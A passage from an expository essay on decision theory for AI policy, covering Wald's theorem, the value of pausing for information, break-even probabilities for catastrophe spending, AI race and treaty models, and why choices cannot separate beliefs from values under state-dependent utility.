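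An example with two urns makes the case for tossing a coin more persuasive. One holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and the other holds 100 white and black balls in unknown proportions. You can win a prize by drawing white from the first urn, or by naming a colour and drawing it from the second. Greinecker and Kuzmics explain in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) that no belief about the second urn can justify choosing the first, because at least one of the second urn's colours must have a chance of 50% or more. Someone may still prefer the first urn because its contents are known. The statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that such a person could toss a coin to decide which colour to name and win half the time, whatever the second urn contains.

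Greinecker and Kuzmics also found a setting that needs no coin toss. An asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a trader who is unsure of the odds buys at prices below −0.5, sells at prices above 0.5 and does nothing in between, much like the man with the gap between 0.05 and 0.30. Suppose he has to leave instructions before he sees the price, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. If he chooses to buy at any price below 0 and sell at any price above it, he earns 0.125 more on average than under his original rule, whatever the asset turns out to be worth. The random price replaces the coin toss. They also prove a more general version for traders who are unsure how prices relate to values. Parliaments rarely get such an opportunity, so for them the argument still needs a lottery.

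It also requires the parliament to judge a lottery with known chances by its average loss. This premise is awkward if we hoped to derive the use of probability without first assuming it. In *Complete Class*, a post on the forum LessWrong that defends Wald's theorem as a foundation for decision theory, abramdemski (2018) grants that lotteries are central to the argument and sketches a way to treat the coin as one more uncertain part of the world. But the premise seems mild in a dispute about AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to using probabilities for coins or asteroids.

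### What Wald's theorem leaves open

The probability that justifies an option may be 0 or 1. Suppose a careless version of Permit has a loss of 0 if AI is benign and 110 if AI is dangerous. Permit does equally well if AI is benign and better if AI is dangerous, so the careless version is a best choice only for someone who is certain that AI is benign. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, give a condition that excludes such cases. If there are finitely many options and states, and nothing does at least as well as an option in every state and better in some, then that option is optimal under a distribution that gives every state a probability above zero.

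With infinitely many options, this guarantee can fail. A reader of abramdemski's post gave the example of forecasting the probability that a coin will land heads, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. Every other forecast does worse than 0 if the coin lands tails, so no other forecast does at least as well as 0 in both outcomes. Yet only someone certain of tails would choose 0.

The theorem also excludes very little. Permit, License and Ban all pass its test in the original table, so it doesn't settle the choice between Cowen's policy and Alexander's. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) describes this as the general situation among statisticians, who agree on discarding rules that others beat but not on how to choose among the rest. Even when the theorem excludes a policy, it may not show which rival to adopt. Ban passes the test and the bad license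 fails it, but a parliament that switched from that license to Ban would lose 20 instead of 12 if AI proved benign. Rougier makes the same point about statisticians who keep using a rule that fails the test because they don't know which rule beats it.

Like Savage's theorem, Wald's complete class theorem does not show that anyone holds a belief. The probability that would make sense of a choice is only an *as-if probability*. Kuzmics (2017) explains in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that a person who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximising expected value under some probability, but may have preferences that no such probability fits. We could not tell this from the person's choices alone.

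### Waiting as a choice

Many people who find the odds too uncertain would rather wait than choose, but waiting belongs in the table too, with its own losses and its own range. Doctors have treated it this way since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which shows that a doctor should order a test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the doctor would withhold treatment even after a positive result, and above the upper one, the doctor would treat even after a negative result. In the tuberculosis study, testing was worthwhile between 8.2% and 97% for stable hospital patients and between 0.08% and 23% for unstable ones. De Rooij and colleagues add that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even between the thresholds.

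A study that settled whether AI is dangerous would let the parliament permit benign AI at no loss and ban dangerous AI at a loss of 20, so the parliament's expected loss would be 20*p*. The *expected value of information* is how much lower this is than the expected loss of the best choice available now.

| *p* | Best choice now | Expected loss now | Expected loss with the answer | Value of the answer |
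|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Permit | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 10% | License | 7.2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 25% | License | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 50% | License or Ban | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | Ban | 20 | 16 | 4 |

If the study requires a pause in development that costs 6, pausing is the best option at any probability from 16.7% to 70%. That range includes 25% and 50% but not the other three probabilities. Pausing replaces License in the upper part of License's range and Ban in the lower part of Ban's.

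The range depends on how likely the study is to produce an answer and on whether the pause removes the danger while it lasts. If the study has only a three-in-four chance of producing an answer, and otherwise leaves the parliament where it started, the pause is best only from 33.3% to 60%. If the chance is one in two, the pause is never best. The danger may also continue during the pause, for instance because developers abroad carry on. If that adds 5 to the loss from dangerous AI, the range shrinks to between 28.6% and 56%, even if the study is certain to produce an answer.

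Postponing a law differs from pausing development because AI stays on the market in the meantime. Suppose that postponement causes no loss if AI is benign, that the answer will certainly come, and that if AI is dangerous there is an even chance of the full loss of 100 before the answer comes. The expected loss if AI is dangerous is then the average of 100 and 20, or 60. Postponement therefore has an overall expected loss of 60*p*, which is the lowest of any option when *p* is below 14.3%. A government that postpones legislation and one that pauses development may both say they are waiting for better evidence, but in this example no single probability fits both policies.

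Current proposals for delay are meant to reduce the risk as well as provide an answer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that uses what it learns during a pause to make its later work safer, while its existing systems remain hazardous. In the model, another month of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces future risk by more than it adds to present risk. In one numerical example, a pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

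The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours much less delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, he recommends moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project could therefore come from different views of the harms and benefits of a long delay, even if they agree on the odds of disaster.

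An observer who sees a government pause AI development thus has to infer at least two unknown probabilities from one decision. In the example with the study, the decision may reveal more about the parliament's confidence in the research than about its fears of AI. The decision is compatible with any *p* from 16.7% to 70%, but whatever *p* is, a pause that costs 6 makes sense only if the study has at least a 60% chance of producing an answer.

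## How is the break-even probability of a catastrophe calculated?

A *break-even probability* is the probability, or reduction in probability, at which a policy's expected benefit equals its cost. For the pause, it is a 60% chance of getting an answer. Analysts can calculate a break-even probability before anyone has chosen a policy and without saying how likely the danger is, because they need only the policy's cost and the size of the loss it might prevent.

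### The formula

Suppose a policy costs *C* whatever happens, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*. The probability of catastrophe is *p*₀ without the policy and *p*₁ with it. The expected loss is then *p*₀*L* without the policy and *C* + *p*₁*L* with it, so the policy pays if

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *C*/*L*.

The left side is the *risk difference*, the probability of catastrophe if the government does not act minus the probability if it does. Spending 1 to guard against a loss of 1,000 is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. A fall from 50% to 49.8% justifies the spending as much as a fall from 0.2% to zero.

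Few policies remove a risk entirely. If a policy removes a fraction *r* of the risk, the risk difference is *r* times *p*₀, so the policy pays if

*p*₀ > *C*/(*rL*).

A policy that costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000 therefore pays only if the risk starts above 1%.

In this formula, License has a cost of 4. Its *r* is 0.68 because it prevents 68 of the 100 that Permit would lose to dangerous AI. The threshold is 5.9%, which is where License's implied range begins. The arithmetic is the same whether a policy makes the disaster smaller, as License does, or less likely.

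The break-even probability also depends on which alternative a policy is compared with. Ban costs 20 and prevents the whole loss of 100, so it breaks even with Permit at a probability of 20%. At 30%, Ban has an expected loss of 20 and Permit has one of 30, but License has one of only 13.6. An analyst who compares an expensive policy only with doing nothing can therefore approve it when a cheaper one would do better.

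### Juries and doctors

John Kaplan, a law professor at Stanford, applied this reasoning to criminal trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). If convicting an innocent defendant does harm *I* and acquitting a guilty one does harm *G*, convicting has the lower expected harm when the probability of guilt exceeds *I*/(*I* + *G*). A juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only when that probability is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the juror thinks the two are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%, which is roughly the standard in civil cases.

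Kaplan's formula has a sum in the denominator because a wrongful conviction does harm only if the defendant is innocent, whereas the government bears the cost *C* in every case. The difference matters for juries but hardly affects the result for catastrophes. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 1,000, dividing the cost by the loss gives 0.1%, while Kaplan's formula gives 0.0999%.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the same expression for medicine in 1975. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds the harm of treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. The calculated thresholds of 2% to 3% for tuberculosis imply that the benefit is about 32 to 49 times the harm. A doctor who disagrees with the threshold can use trials and patient records to dispute that ratio.

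### Which rules apply to US regulators?

American agencies follow Circular A-4, a guide to regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It recommends break-even analysis, or threshold analysis, for rules with benefits that an agency cannot put a dollar value on. The agency asks how small those benefits could be before the rule was no longer worth its cost.

The September 2003 edition of the circular is in force. OMB (2023) replaced it, but in January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directing OMB's director to revoke the new edition and reinstate the old one. OMB issued a memorandum doing so on 12 February 2025, and its list of memoranda, which runs to June 2026, has no later one on the circular. OMB's *Circulars* web page still links to the 2023 edition, but the order and the memorandum carry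 more weight.

The order also requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for every new one. But according to the office's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), agencies may still issue a regulation only after making a reasoned finding that its benefits justify its costs, unless a law prohibits that test.

### How many attacks would justify the spending?

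Security agencies have used break-even analysis because they can add up what a measure costs but have little idea how many attacks it will prevent. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule requiring travellers, including US and Canadian citizens, to show a passport or a similar document at land borders. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, analysed the proposed rule in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008).

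Willis and LaTourrette took their estimate of the risk from a commercial model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. The model put the expected annual loss from terrorism in the United States at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, depending on how one values deaths and injuries. This loss is the product of *p*₀ and *L*, so they solved for *r* and found that the rule would break even if it reduced the risk by 7% to 13%. The required reduction would be 14% to 26% if the true risk were half the model's estimate, and 3.5% to 6.6% if it were double.

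The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied the method to all US domestic security in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They put the extra spending since the September 2001 attacks at $75 billion a year and assumed, generously in their view, that it removed 45% of the risk. For an attack that would cause $100 million of damage, such as the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, the formula gives 75,000/(0.45 × 100), or 1,667 attacks a year. The spending would be worthwhile only if terrorists would carry out more than four such attacks a day without any of these security measures.

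The break-even rate depends heavily on the size of the attack. With a loss of $5 billion, the same formula gives 33 attacks a year, and with $200 billion, an attack on the scale of 2001, it gives one every 14 months. Mueller and Stewart's case against the spending is strong for car bombs and weaker for a nuclear weapon in a city. Even someone who fears a nuclear attack has to believe the danger is rather high to justify the spending, and the formula shows how high.

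### A worked example for AI

Suppose the US government considers spending $300 billion, about 1% of a year's national income, to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone in the country. Federal agencies put a price on reducing the risk of death, called the *value of a statistical life*, and the Department of Transportation has recently used figures a little above $13 million. At $13 million per life, the loss of the whole population of about 340 million would be $4,420 trillion. The spending breaks even if it lowers the probability of that loss by 300 billion divided by 4,420 trillion, or about 1 in 15,000.

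Agencies derive the value of a life mostly from how people treat small risks, such as the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, not from what people would pay to avoid certain death. The total of $4,420 trillion therefore doesn't have to be an amount that anyone could pay. A value of $13 million means that a person would give up about $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. The $300 billion comes to $882 per American, so the calculation compares $882 with the value to each person of reducing their own chance of death by 1 in 15,000. Safety regulators normally make comparisons of this kind. The $13 million figure becomes less reliable for large reductions in risk, since it implies that removing a 10% chance of death would be worth $1.3 million to each person, which most people could not pay.

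Every input is open to dispute, and some matter more than others.

| Change to the example | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 14,700 |
| The policy costs $3 trillion | 1 in 1,470 |
| The catastrophe kills one American in ten | 1 in 1,470 |
| Each life counts for $6.5 million | 1 in 7,370 |
| Children's lives count for twice as much | 1 in 17,900 |
| The loss includes all 8.2 billion people, at $13 million each | 1 in 355,000 |
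| The deaths come in 30 years, discounted at 2% a year | 1 in 8,130 |
| The deaths come in 30 years, discounted at 3% a year | 1 in 6,070 |
| The deaths come in 30 years, discounted at 7% a year | 1 in 1,940 |

The row on children reflects a 2024 decision by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates products such as toys and furniture, to value the life of anyone under 18 at twice an adult's. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks regulation, puts the resulting figure at up to about $26 million. The commission withdrew the policy in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission three years earlier that the approach had no sound rationale. Doubling the value of children's lives changes the threshold here by less than a fifth.

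Discounting makes a bigger difference, and the rate depends on the edition of the circular. The 2003 edition uses rates of 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 edition used a default of 2%. Without any official saying anything about AI, a return to the older edition could raise the threshold for a catastrophe thirty years away by about a third at the 3% rate, or more than quadruple it at 7%.

The table leaves out *r*, which affects the result more than anything in it. The risk must start above 0.68% if the spending removes 1% of it, and above 6.8% if the spending removes only 0.1%. We can also use the forecasting tournament's estimates of the risk to calculate how much of it the spending must remove. At the median expert's 3% estimate for extinction, the $300 billion is worth spending if it removes more than about 0.23% of the risk. At the median superforecaster's 0.38%, it must remove more than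 about 1.8%. The forecasts cover the period to 2100, and discounting the later deaths would raise both of these required reductions.

### Economic growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, examines how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society can stop using it at any time. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Using AI for another year therefore gains 10% of a year's consumption and risks a loss worth six years' consumption, which is worthwhile as long as the annual risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Since the assumed risk is only 1%, society should start using AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, so the tolerable risk falls,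 and at some point they should stop.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, society should run it for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have faced a 33% chance of extinction. Jones thinks it plausible that the value of extra consumption falls faster, and in his next case society should stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%. Well-being in that case can rise only one-sixth above its present level, so no amount of wealth could justify a one-off risk above 1 in 7. Jones adds that the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also brings medical progress that makes people live longer, because it then saves lives as well as risking them.

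*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones's second paper, starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its national income, in lost economic activity, to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per head. Spread over twenty years, that value would justify spending about 5% of income a year if the spending removed the whole risk. Jones then varied the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending, and found that at least 1% of income a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. This is consistent with the worked example, in which spending $300 billion a year for ten years would break even if it removed about 7% of a 1% risk.

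In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom also counts only people who already exist, and his threshold is much higher because he thinks they could gain so much. He supposes that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy young adult, which would give them a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it then increases their expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence only doubled the 40 years, the threshold would be 50%.

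The 97% figure is quoted more often than the threshold for delay, but it compares launching with never launching. The decision that governments and companies face is closer to whether to launch now or later. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and on Bostrom's assumptions those people miss the gain. In a simplified version of his argument, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points multiplied by the chance of success. At a 20% risk, that is 0.6 points. Someone who believes that a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 18% should therefore wait, even though 20% is far below 97%.

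### Two models of a race

The thresholds so far assume a single decision-maker. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two rival states, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would be ruinous for both states. A state that wins after pausing has no such risk, but pausing makes it less likely to win. The usual calculation solves for the break-even probability, but they fix the probability and solve for *C*, here the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured in units of the value of a safe win.

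Their formulas give the following values of *C*, above which a state should pause. In the base case, neither state is ahead, the winner takes everything, and both states are fairly sure what it takes to win.

| Position of the state | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level, with a winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
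| Ahead by 0.2 | always | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The base case scores losing to the rival as zero, so a *C* of 1.6 means that the gap between defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Both states race if *C* is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. When one state is ahead and *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it.

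In the model, a state that gives up less safety takes less risk but also gains less speed. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the base-case threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to 5.2, even though racing is safer. The model is therefore a poor guide to a world in which safety research reduces the risk without slowing anyone down.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are closer to being met. They cite open letters, polls and the founding of government safety institutes as signs that states now see the cost of losing control as higher. These show that more people are worried, but not whether *C* has passed 1.6, or even which estimate people have raised, the cost or the probability. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

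Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two powers would keep a treaty on AI if special chips let each side verify what the other was doing. Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth *U*, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If *d* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the probability that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, then cheating is worth *U*(1 − *d*)*q*. The treaty holds if this is less than 1.

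With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, the treaty holds as long as the cheat's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that chips which exposed cheating quickly would keep it well below that. We can also solve for the probability of catastrophe, which must exceed 1 − 1/(*Uq*). A side with an 80% chance of winning would keep the treaty only if it put the risk above 16.7%, and a side certain to win only if it put the risk above a third. (The paper gives this last threshold as 1/*U*, or two-thirds, but that doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

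The break-even probability depends mostly on the choice of *U*. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that mainly want to keep what they have, for which *U* is near 1, and states that value all additional territory and resources equally, for which it could be from 2 to 10. If *U* is 10, even a state with only a 50% chance of winning by cheating would be deterred only by a risk of catastrophe above 80%. They also admit that treating defeat as equal to extinction is unrealistic. A state that would rather be conquered than destroyed has less to fear from starting a race and losing it, so cheating becomes more tempting.

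### When the loss is enormous

The threshold *C*/*L* shrinks as the loss grows. If we add a hundred trillion future people to the worked example, at the same $13 million each, the $300 billion cost breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 4 billion. Whether to count them in *L* is a dispute about values. Almost any project that someone connects with extinction would pass a test this lenient, including projects that work against each other. Nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 4 billion or raises it by the same amount.

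A policy may also reduce one catastrophic risk and increase another. A strict licensing regime might make American developers more careful but help a less careful rival abroad overtake them. Suppose it reduces the first risk by 1 in 5,000 and increases the second by 1 in 6,000, and that either catastrophe would kill everyone. The first reduction is three times the threshold of 1 in 15,000, but the net reduction is only 1 in 30,000, so the policy is not worth its cost. If the second risk rose by 1 in 4,000, the policy would be harmful even if it were free. The larger the loss, the less the cost matters and the more the decision depends on whether the policy lowers or raises the total risk. An official who cites a tiny break-even probability to support a policy still has to show that the policy lowers it.

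### Does a threshold settle anything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defended break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He argued that it makes a decision more disciplined even when the benefits are unknown, because the agency has to state what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile. It works best when the agency can at least put a lower or upper limit on the benefits.

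The Justice Department's 2012 rule against prison rape is a good case for break-even analysis. The rule cost about $470 million a year, and the department estimated that some 200,000 people were sexually abused in custody annually. If preventing a serious assault is worth $300,000, the rule needed to prevent about 1,600 a year to break even, less than 1% of the total. A reader who doubts the $300,000 figure or the rule's effectiveness may still find the case for the rule persuasive.

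Daniel Farber, another legal scholar, doubted in his reply, *Breaking Bad? The Uneasy Case for Regulatory Breakeven Analysis* (2014), that the exercise helps much when regulators know very little about the benefits. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner went further in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), arguing that agencies should put their rough guesses into numbers. An agency that calculates a threshold and then issues the rule has judged that the benefits exceed it, whether or not it explains why. I think this criticism is right about what the method leaves out, but an agency can still use the threshold to see how good its guess needs to be, and often a very rough one will do.

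In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency said that putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air had conveyed more certainty than the evidence supports, and that it would stop doing so while it looked for alternatives. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the agency will still estimate the reduction in emissions, and that the Clean Air Act never required it to weigh industry's costs against monetized benefits. Leaving out the money value doesn't remove the trade-off, because anyone can divide the cost of such a rule by the tons of pollution it prevents to find what preventing a ton must be worth for the rule to break even.

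An AI policy is harder to judge than the prison rule because there is no count of past catastrophes and no record of how well similar measures have worked. Most forecasters report a risk well above the threshold of 1 in 15,000, but the threshold applies to the reduction in risk that the $300 billion would buy, which they have not forecast. Some of the money might go to training researchers who later build more dangerous systems, in which case *r* could be negative.

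## Can a choice show what someone believes apart from what they value?

A break-even calculation takes the losses as given. To infer from a policy what probability a government assigns to an event, an observer must know how bad the government considers each possible loss. Without that knowledge, the observer cannot work out the probability, however many of the government's choices are on record.

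Suppose one regulator accepts the loss figures in the three-option table and thinks the probability of danger is 1/3. Another thinks the probability is 1/2 but halves every loss in the dangerous column.

| Option | First regulator's expected loss | Second regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 100 = 33.3 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 50 = 25 |
| License | ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 36 = 14.7 | ½ × 4 + ½ × 18 = 11 |
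| Ban | ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 20 = 20 | ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15 |

Each of the second regulator's figures is three-quarters of the first's, so the two regulators rank the options identically and would also agree on where to rank any option added to the list.

An option that loses *b* if AI is benign and *d* if it is dangerous has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*b* + *pd*, where *p* is the probability of danger. Dividing every option's expected loss by 1 − *p* doesn't change which is lowest, and it leaves *b* + *od*, where *o* is the odds of danger, *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds appear only as a multiplier of *d*, so if we double the odds and halve every *d*, each option's total stays the same. Halving only the differences between the *d*s still preserves the ranking of the options, because adding the same amount to every option's loss in one state raises all the expected losses equally.

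New evidence doesn't separate the two regulators either. Suppose an accident occurs that both consider four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The standard rule for updating probabilities multiplies each regulator's odds by four, so the first regulator's odds rise from 1:2 to 2:1 and the second's from 1:1 to 4:1. The second's odds are still double the first's, so the two keep making the same choices. The economists Karni and Schmeidler (1991) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that this holds generally.

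A regulator who permits AI may therefore think danger is unlikely or may give it little weight. A regulator who counts losses in the dangerous column at a tenth of their value, perhaps because they would come after the next election, would permit AI at any probability of danger up to 38% instead of 5.9%. The doctors who won't treat tuberculosis at the calculated threshold may give the harm of the drugs more weight than it has in the calculations.

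### Aumann's letter to Savage

Utility is *state-dependent* when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world obtains. If the states have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and an outcome *x* is worth *u*ᵢ(*x*) in state *i*, a person who maximises expected value ranks acts by the sum of *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) over all the states, where *x*ᵢ is the act's outcome in state *i*. For any positive numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, multiplying each *p*ᵢ by *a*ᵢ and dividing each *u*ᵢ by *a*ᵢ leaves every product unchanged. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total corrects that without changing any ranking.

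Since we can pick any positive numbers, we can turn the original probabilities into any others that are above zero in the same states. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, concludes that choices alone support only one inference about belief: if a person cares what they receive when an event occurs, they give that event a probability above zero.

Savage's theorem yields a single probability only because it assumes that each outcome is worth the same in every state. The mathematician Robert Aumann challenged this assumption in a letter published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. His example was Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her.

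In Baccelli's retelling, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants to use his bets to infer how likely he thinks she is to survive an operation. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, but would enjoy money only half as much without her. He will then be indifferent between winning $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. Using Savage's method, she would infer that he gives her a 2/3 chance, so she may go ahead with an operation that he thinks she has only a 1/2 chance of surviving.

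Sometimes a person's choices conflict with the assumption that money is worth the same to him in every state. Suppose Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, and a sum of money would then be worth only its square root to him. He thinks there is a 10% chance that she recovers within a week and a 50% chance that she dies. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on the quick recovery, which is worth 10 to him against 5. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death, which is worth 1.5 against 0.9. If money had the same worth in every state, no probabilities would fit both choices, because the first would imply that recovery is more likely and the second that death is. The choices of the husband who enjoys money half as much don't reveal a problem, because they satisfy all of Savage's conditions.

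Savage replied that Aumann had misdescribed the outcomes. Mr Smith's possible outcomes are "$100 and my wife is alive" and "$100 and my wife is dead", and each can have a fixed value. But Savage's method then requires Mr Smith to rank impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$100 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. Savage was willing to consider such acts, and wrote that he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation. Baccelli also objects that the new description rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists use it routinely.

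Anyone who wants to use outcomes of constant value also has to decide which outcomes those are. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated this with currencies in 1990. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if the government wins an election and 200 yen if the opposition does. A trader who is indifferent between getting a dollar if the government wins and a dollar if the opposition wins seems to think them equally likely to win. But because of the exchange rates, he is also indifferent between getting 100 yen if the government wins and 200 yen if the opposition does. If we treat the yen as constant in value, his probability for the opposition is 1/3, and we cannot determine from his trades which currency to use.

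### What would it take to separate them?

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze looked for a solution in cases where people can influence events. An archer who will receive $100 for missing a target may miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to how good he thinks he is. But how hard he tries depends partly on how much he wants each result, so an observer can learn about what he wants from his effort. Baccelli objects that Mr Smith cannot affect the operation. Drèze's approach suits a government better, because a government does affect how dangerous AI is. But an observer would have to use the same few decisions to work out how effective the government thinks its measures are.

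Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people about imaginary choices with stated probabilities. For example, we could ask Mrs Smith's husband to imagine that her chances of survival are even, then choose between an extra $100 if she lives and an extra $200 if she dies. If he is indifferent, money is worth half as much to him without her. We can then correct the 2 to 1 odds we inferred from his real bets to even odds.

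The same questions would work on a minister. Suppose she says she would choose Permit if the probability of danger were below 6% and License if it were above. If she votes for Permit, her own probability is below 6%, whatever losses she has in mind. She might answer such questions even if she refuses to state a probability.

This method has to rely on what people say. Mr Smith can't act on odds he doesn't believe, so nobody can observe his imaginary choices. Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in this way. That gives up much of the appeal of Ramsey's approach, which measures belief by what people do. An observer who trusts the minister's answers about imaginary probabilities also has little reason to distrust her if she states a real one.

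In their 1991 paper, Karni and Schmeidler settled for the convention of treating a very small gain as equally valuable in every state. This gives a unique probability that correctly predicts when a cautious investor will buy some of a risky asset. They warn that this probability need not be what the investor believes, and it can change when the investor becomes richer.

Experimenters can try to avoid the problem by stating the stakes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small language models. They first asked each model for the probability of some event, such as a student dropping out. Then, in a new prompt with the same evidence, they added the penalty for each mistake. If the penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who drops out, support is the better choice when the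 probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

When the models answered without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they reported in the same answer. They also reported different probabilities once they were shown the stakes, although the evidence was the same. Anyone who inferred the models' probabilities from their decisions would often have been wrong, even knowing the stakes. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions for three of the six models, and further training reduced both the contradictions and the shifts in reported probability. Other tests have found the leading models, which are far larger, fairly coherent.

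The experiment also assumes that the models adopt the stated costs. If a model puts a student's risk of dropping out at 5% but recommends support, it may have applied the costs wrongly, or its training may have led it to treat dropping out as worse than the prompt says, and a single decision can't show which. When the researchers withheld one or both costs, there was no threshold to apply. Yet before further training, the models that answered directly could tell which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases.

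### Bets on the end of the world

State-dependent utility affects real bets on AI. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). If a dollar is worth the same to MacAskill's side whether they win or lose, they should want the bet only if they think the probability is above 60/300, or 20%. But people would probably be richer after such growth, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. If it mattered half as much, the break-even odds would double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the break-even probability would rise to 33%.

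If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect on a bet, so a ticket that pays $1,000 if humanity goes extinct is worthless both to someone who is sure extinction is coming and to someone who is sure it isn't. Baccelli describes a version of Mr Smith in the same position. If his wife dies, no sum of money will matter to him, so he will pay nothing for a ticket on her death, and by Savage's method he counts as certain that she will live. Asking him about imaginary choices could show that grief rather than confidence explains his refusal, but it could not reveal what probability he assigns to her death.

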